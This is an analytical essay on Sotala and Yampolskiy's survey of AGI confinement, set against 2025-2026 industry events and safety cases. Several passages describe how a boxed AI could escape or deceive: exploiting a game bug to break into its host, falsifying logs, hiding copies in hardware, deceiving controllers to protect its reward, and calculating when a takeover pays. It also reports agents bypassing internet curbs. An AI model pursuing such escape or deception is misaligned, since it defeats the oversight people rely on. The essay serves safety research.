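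The assumption that projects comply independently is also unrealistic. If all 20 projects used the same box because the same law required it, they would tend to comply or fail together, and the chance that all complied could rise as high as 95%. A race would lower each project's 95% chance of complying, because each release would give the remaining projects a reason to follow. Some projects would also be less careful than others. When SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, consulted small and medium-sized AI firms, they commonly said that the possible misuse of civilian technology was rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped to deal with it than the major companies.

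Safe designs face much the same difficulty as boxes. As Bengio points out, even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs, it is not clear how they would stop others from building dangerous ones. When Sotala and Yampolskiy write "until safe AGIs were developed", they therefore assume that safe AGIs would somehow protect people from unsafe ones. If they would not, the need for universal adoption counts against value learning as much as against boxing.

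### Could one team or one law bind everybody?

Karnofsky had an answer to the problem of other projects. He thought that turning on a tool-Oracle a day before anyone else might give its owners a decisive advantage, because they could ask it how to build superweapons and then control everyone else, including those trying to build AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the idea but don't reply to it. If it worked, it would meet their requirement, since there would be no other projects.

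Using a tool AI to take control of the world before rivals do would be dangerous. The team would have to carry out plans it might not understand, quickly and against opponents, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expect people to stop checking under those conditions. The outcome would also depend on who came first. Karnofsky considered the tool safe only in the hands of someone with good intentions, particularly someone willing to let others put checks on him, and he thought the first reckless person to turn one on would probably win. The team may also be unable to keep its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists the "durable lead assumption" among three failed assumptions behind the policy of giving up regulation to win the AI race. That paper is about nations, and Karnofsky needed only a short lead, but a short lead would be enough only if the team could turn it into control of the world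 almost at once.

A law that bound all projects would be less drastic. Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation, but they fear that the economic and military value of AGI and the difficulty of verifying treaties could lead to unstoppable arms races. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more hopeful in one respect. It argues that racing leaves every nation more vulnerable, and governments that came to believe this would each have a selfish reason to regulate.

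So far the rules fall well short of binding everyone. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US executive order under which the government asks "participating developers" for access to certain models, selected by their cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement does not cover developers who don't participate.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet released a confined AGI under commercial pressure, so recent events test the prediction only indirectly, but they show what companies choose when a system that acts is more useful than one that answers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Developers have given agents tools and internet access because these let agents get more done. They do the same in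 their own laboratories. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this of oracles, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most companies that deploy agents think the agents are too limited to cause a catastrophe, and they may be right. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about what an owner would do with a system he believed to be dangerous.

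Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its policy and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise concerned development rather than confinement, but it failed as the argument about arms races predicts, when a company known for caution concluded that it should not stop alone.

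The events of the following summer are evidence against this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the system had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI thus held back a commercially valuable system that it had reason to distrust.

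OpenAI also announced in September that it would pause "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In effect, the company took away the models' means of acting and brought them closer to oracles. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss only the change from oracle to agent, but this pause shows that an owner can reverse it.

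These decisions count against any claim that competition always wins, but they do not come close to meeting the universality requirement. The companies acted after their systems had caused trouble, and OpenAI plans to resume training once it is confident in its additional safeguards. Restraint at one company also does not bind its rivals. On 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

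Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in the 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps require its competitors and foreign governments to agree.

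## What the authors would combine with confinement

In the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy would develop confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses, all of which could help a cautious team build a safer AGI. They think regulation and the enhancement of human abilities could also reduce the risk somewhat. For the long term, when people will need to guarantee the safety of free-acting AGIs, Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer value learning, "if it could be made to work". Their second choice is a human-like architecture, which copies mechanisms of the human brain and seems less reliable but possibly easier to build. Formal verification would support either approach.

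Confinement is mainly a way to gain time. Motivational weaknesses would give an AGI less reason to attack its box, regulation would cover projects that don't use confinement, and value learning, if it worked, would make confinement unnecessary. But value learning also needs something like confinement at first. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a value learner could do vast damage before it understood what it was doing wrong, and a box might contain it until then.

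### Ready-made confinement software

Sotala and Yampolskiy's most practical suggestion is to develop off-the-shelf confinement software that is cheap and easy to use. A small team working on a narrower program might find that it has built an AGI. The team would have spent little on security because it did not expect to need any, but its AGI may still be limited enough for a simple box to hold. If the software takes an afternoon to install, the team will probably use it, and so might a team that thinks AGI risk is nonsense, whereas only teams that were already careful would spend a year building a box.

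Sotala and Yampolskiy also caution that running an elementary confinement program may give researchers a false sense of security, so that they think they have done their duty. For example, suppose that each test of an AGI carries a 2% risk of escape and that confinement software halves this. Without the software, a nervous team runs ten tests, at a total risk of about 18%. If the software makes the team confident enough to run thirty, the total risk rises to about 26%. The software raises the total risk if it leads the team to run more than about twenty tests.

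Confinement is also much less reliable when people add it to an AGI that nobody designed for it. A team that builds an AGI unexpectedly will not have designed it for confinement, so the software would work worst for the people who need it most. A weak box is still better than none if they remain careful.

Yampolskiy pursued the idea with James Babcock and János Kramár in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They argued that earlier proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects. They called containment light if it was about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slowed the work, and heavy if it severely hindered it. Their example of heavy containment was Yampolskiy's own idea of limiting an AGI to a few multiple-choice questions. They thought that researchers of the day needed only light containment and would accept nothing heavier, but that light containment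 would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. OpenAI later adopted a similar scale in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which a system with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well.

Babcock and colleagues also describe how an AGI might escape without having freedom as a goal. Suppose researchers train an AGI to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside such a game and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the highest it can store. The AGI might do the same, find that the program reporting its score can handle larger numbers, and break into the host computer to get a higher score. It would then be running on a server from which it might discover the internet. The tests that could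 have warned the researchers of this danger would therefore have been unsafe to run.

Even on a computer disconnected from the internet, an AGI could still falsify its test results or hide a copy of itself in the hardware. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container that also protects the logs, shuts the AGI down if it misbehaves and restores the machine after each test. They knew of no software that did all this. A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reported that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they had looked at had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They proposed combining several different products, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container.

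Their view of containment's purpose closely matches the survey's. They call it a tool for testing AGIs with more robust safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility (helping, or at least not resisting, when their creators correct them). The 2016 paper cites the survey, but only on the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive and what designs it will need. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the guidelines became a book chapter in 2019. The survey's cover sheet lists a work by Babcock and others, apparently this chapter, among those that cite the survey.

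In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia offered something close to what the survey had asked for. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it is an open-source platform with controls meant to keep AI agents from breaking out of sandboxes. Free software may be enough for a start-up caught by surprise, but apparently not for a leading laboratory's strongest systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tighter security took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

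### Making an AGI easier to hold

A motivational weakness changes what an AGI wants, so that it has less reason to test the box that limits what it can do.

One proposal is a high discount rate, which makes an AGI care much more about the near future than the distant future. For example, if each year of waiting halved the value it placed on a reward, the reward from a takeover ten years away would have to be 1,024 times as large as an immediate one to be equally attractive. But an AGI can reach distant goals through a series of near ones, each worth pursuing for its own sake. An AGI that gives the distant future little weight may also damage it.

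Carl Shulman proposed goals that are easy to satisfy. An AGI might receive nearly its maximum reward just for continuing to receive a signal, which people could cut off if they suspected misbehaviour. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the maximum reward is 1, that compliance yields 0.99 and that a failed takeover yields 0. If *p* is the chance that a takeover succeeds, attempting one has an expected reward of at most

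*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

so it pays only if *p* is above 99%. Now suppose that compliance yields 1 and a successful takeover yields 100. The expected reward is 100*p*, and any chance above 1% is enough. The first AGI would stay in a box that it was 98% sure it could escape, while the second would try to escape even if it expected to fail 49 times out of 50.

This reasoning assumes that a compliant AGI can count on its reward. If it saw a 5% chance that nervous owners would cut the signal by mistake, compliance would be worth only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, and it would have more reason to attempt a takeover. It would also have a reason to keep its owners calm, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn in a footnote that such an AGI might deceive its controllers and hide anything it suspected they might see as misbehaviour. It could hide an honest mistake for the same reason, and the owners would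 lose the information they need to run the box.

Armstrong's proposal of calculated indifference would make an AGI indifferent to one particular event. In his example, the AGI has explosives attached to its hardware. If it does not care whether they go off, it has no reason to disarm them, and its owners can still shut it down by detonating them. This helps only if the owners realise in time that they should.

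Programmed restrictions forbid certain actions or slow them down. Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that an AGI should consult people and other AGIs extensively while improving itself. An AGI may treat such a rule as an obstacle to its goals. Even if it wanted to remain reluctant to improve quickly, it could build a copy without that reluctance. Sotala and Yampolskiy still expect such restrictions to help control less sophisticated AGIs.

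### Getting the values right

Value learning is meant to remove the reason for confining an AGI. In Daniel Dewey's version, the AGI starts with many possible accounts of what people value and a probability for each, then looks for the best match. This uncertainty can make it cautious. Suppose it is deciding whether to dam a river, and thinks there is a 90% chance that people would value the dam at 10 and a 10% chance that they would consider it a disaster, valued at −1,000. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so it would not build the dam, whereas an AGI with the fixed goal of producing electricity would.

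It is hard to specify what the AGI should learn. People's preferences change and contradict one another, and a drug addict may want the drug while wishing that he did not. Yudkowsky proposed that an AGI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. On one reading, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would develop as they influenced one another. There may also be several valid ways to do this, with no objective grounds for choosing between them.

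Value learning also conflicts with confinement in a way that Sotala and Yampolskiy do not discuss. A value learner has to study people, but a boxed AGI is safer the less it knows about them. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, calls it "tricky and unsafe" to let an AI explore human minds before it shares human values. Researchers could give the AGI a fixed library of recordings instead of live contact, but it could still use what it learned to manipulate anyone who read its answers.

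A human-like AGI might learn human values much as people do, through habit and practice. But even a small difference from humans could give it values that most people would hate, and an exact copy would have human faults. People have a long record of abusing power, and Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the "safe *Homo sapiens*" problem is also unsolved. Less human and more efficient AGIs might also displace such copies.

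Formal verification would let an AGI prove, before changing its own code, that the change would not alter its goals. A box cannot provide this assurance because guards see only what the AGI does. But a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are accurate. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs did not describe how the protocols worked in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it may be impossible to verify that an AGI respects human values, but they want people to try because they see no other way to be highly confident that it does.

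### Would the layers fail together?

Combining imperfect measures helps most if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three fail. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AGI is clever enough to defeat all three. The total risk is then about 5.1%, and a fourth layer barely reduces it if the same AGI can defeat that one too.

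The medium-term measures share a weakness: they all rely on people noticing when something is wrong. An AGI that could deceive its keepers might smuggle a message out of its box, slant its advice as an oracle and go on collecting its reward. Easily satisfied goals are the best candidate for an independent layer of protection. Intelligence alone does not give an AGI a reason to leave, so a brilliant AGI with almost nothing to gain might stay where it was. But its designers would have to give it that motivation, and their ability to choose an AGI's motives is in doubt.

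Alexey Turchin, whom the survey thanks for comments, tried to include as many layers as possible. He modelled his scheme on nuclear power plants, with safe design first, then limits on the AI's abilities, then isolation, and finally ways to stop an AI that has escaped. He lists more than fifty measures, which he calls mutually independent. He thinks that together they would have a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI, but he does not expect them to contain a superintelligence. If he is right about superintelligence, the measures are not independent in the case that matters most, because the AI's greater intelligence would defeat them all.

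Turchin would also use an AGI as rarely as possible. If it answers 1,000 questions and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs. Limiting use reduces the risk from random errors, but an AGI that was waiting for a good opportunity might need only one question. Turchin accepts that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would be unsafe to run even once. His introduction credits Yampolskiy's other papers on containment and does not mention the survey, but he shares its conclusion that boxing is a local solution, because other researchers may refuse to use it.

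### Time and competition

The two-stage plan works only if the first stage lasts until the second is ready. In a hard takeoff, an AGI might become too capable to confine before anyone had finished work on value learning. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that a solution should ideally work for both hard and soft takeoffs. A value learner finished beforehand could meet this standard, but the medium-term measures probably could not. Turchin therefore makes preventing unlimited self-improvement the main purpose of the box. That would keep the takeoff soft in the laboratory using the box, but would not limit AGIs built elsewhere.

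Developers still discover weaknesses through failures in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could do this because the failures were survivable and it had time to correct them, but a hard takeoff might not allow for either condition.

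Competition could weaken all the medium-term measures even if the AGI never resisted them. A box limits what an AGI can deliver, an oracle cannot act for its owner, and an AGI with modest goals may do less than an ambitious one. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that an arms race would give people considerable incentive to loosen or remove these constraints. Regulation is the only medium-term measure aimed at the race itself, so it matters more to the plan than their phrase "somewhat reduce" suggests.

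Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future because most academics did not take the risk seriously. Regulation has come sooner than they expected. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. The framework covers OpenAI's released models but only in some cases those it uses internally, although confinement matters most before release. The company has since asked for international standards to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

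Enhancement might give researchers more time in another way. If people could copy human minds into computers, which nobody has done yet, a team of these "uploads" could run much faster than everyone else and work on safe AGI while little time passed outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy caution that AGI may arrive before uploads do, and that it would probably outpace them eventually.

### From boxes to safety cases

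OpenAI proposed its own combination in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on the most capable models should require structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

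The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would let models attack their sandboxes to find holes, and would store records where an AI cannot alter them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

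OpenAI also combines confinement with other measures, as the survey recommends, but in a different order. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's "first line of defence" is to avoid rewarding models for cheating during training, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy put confinement first. The difference is smaller in practice. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the world. This resembles the survey's two stages, but within the development of a single model. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

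The larger disagreement is about alignment training. Sotala and Yampolskiy were very sceptical of teaching an AGI good behaviour through rewards, because they thought it would behave reliably only in the kinds of situation where people had tested it. The failures that OpenAI's tests missed in July are the sort they feared. By their standard, better rewards would be another medium-term measure and would leave the long-term problem unsolved. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It presents them as a practice from such industries, so it probably reached its combination independently of the survey.
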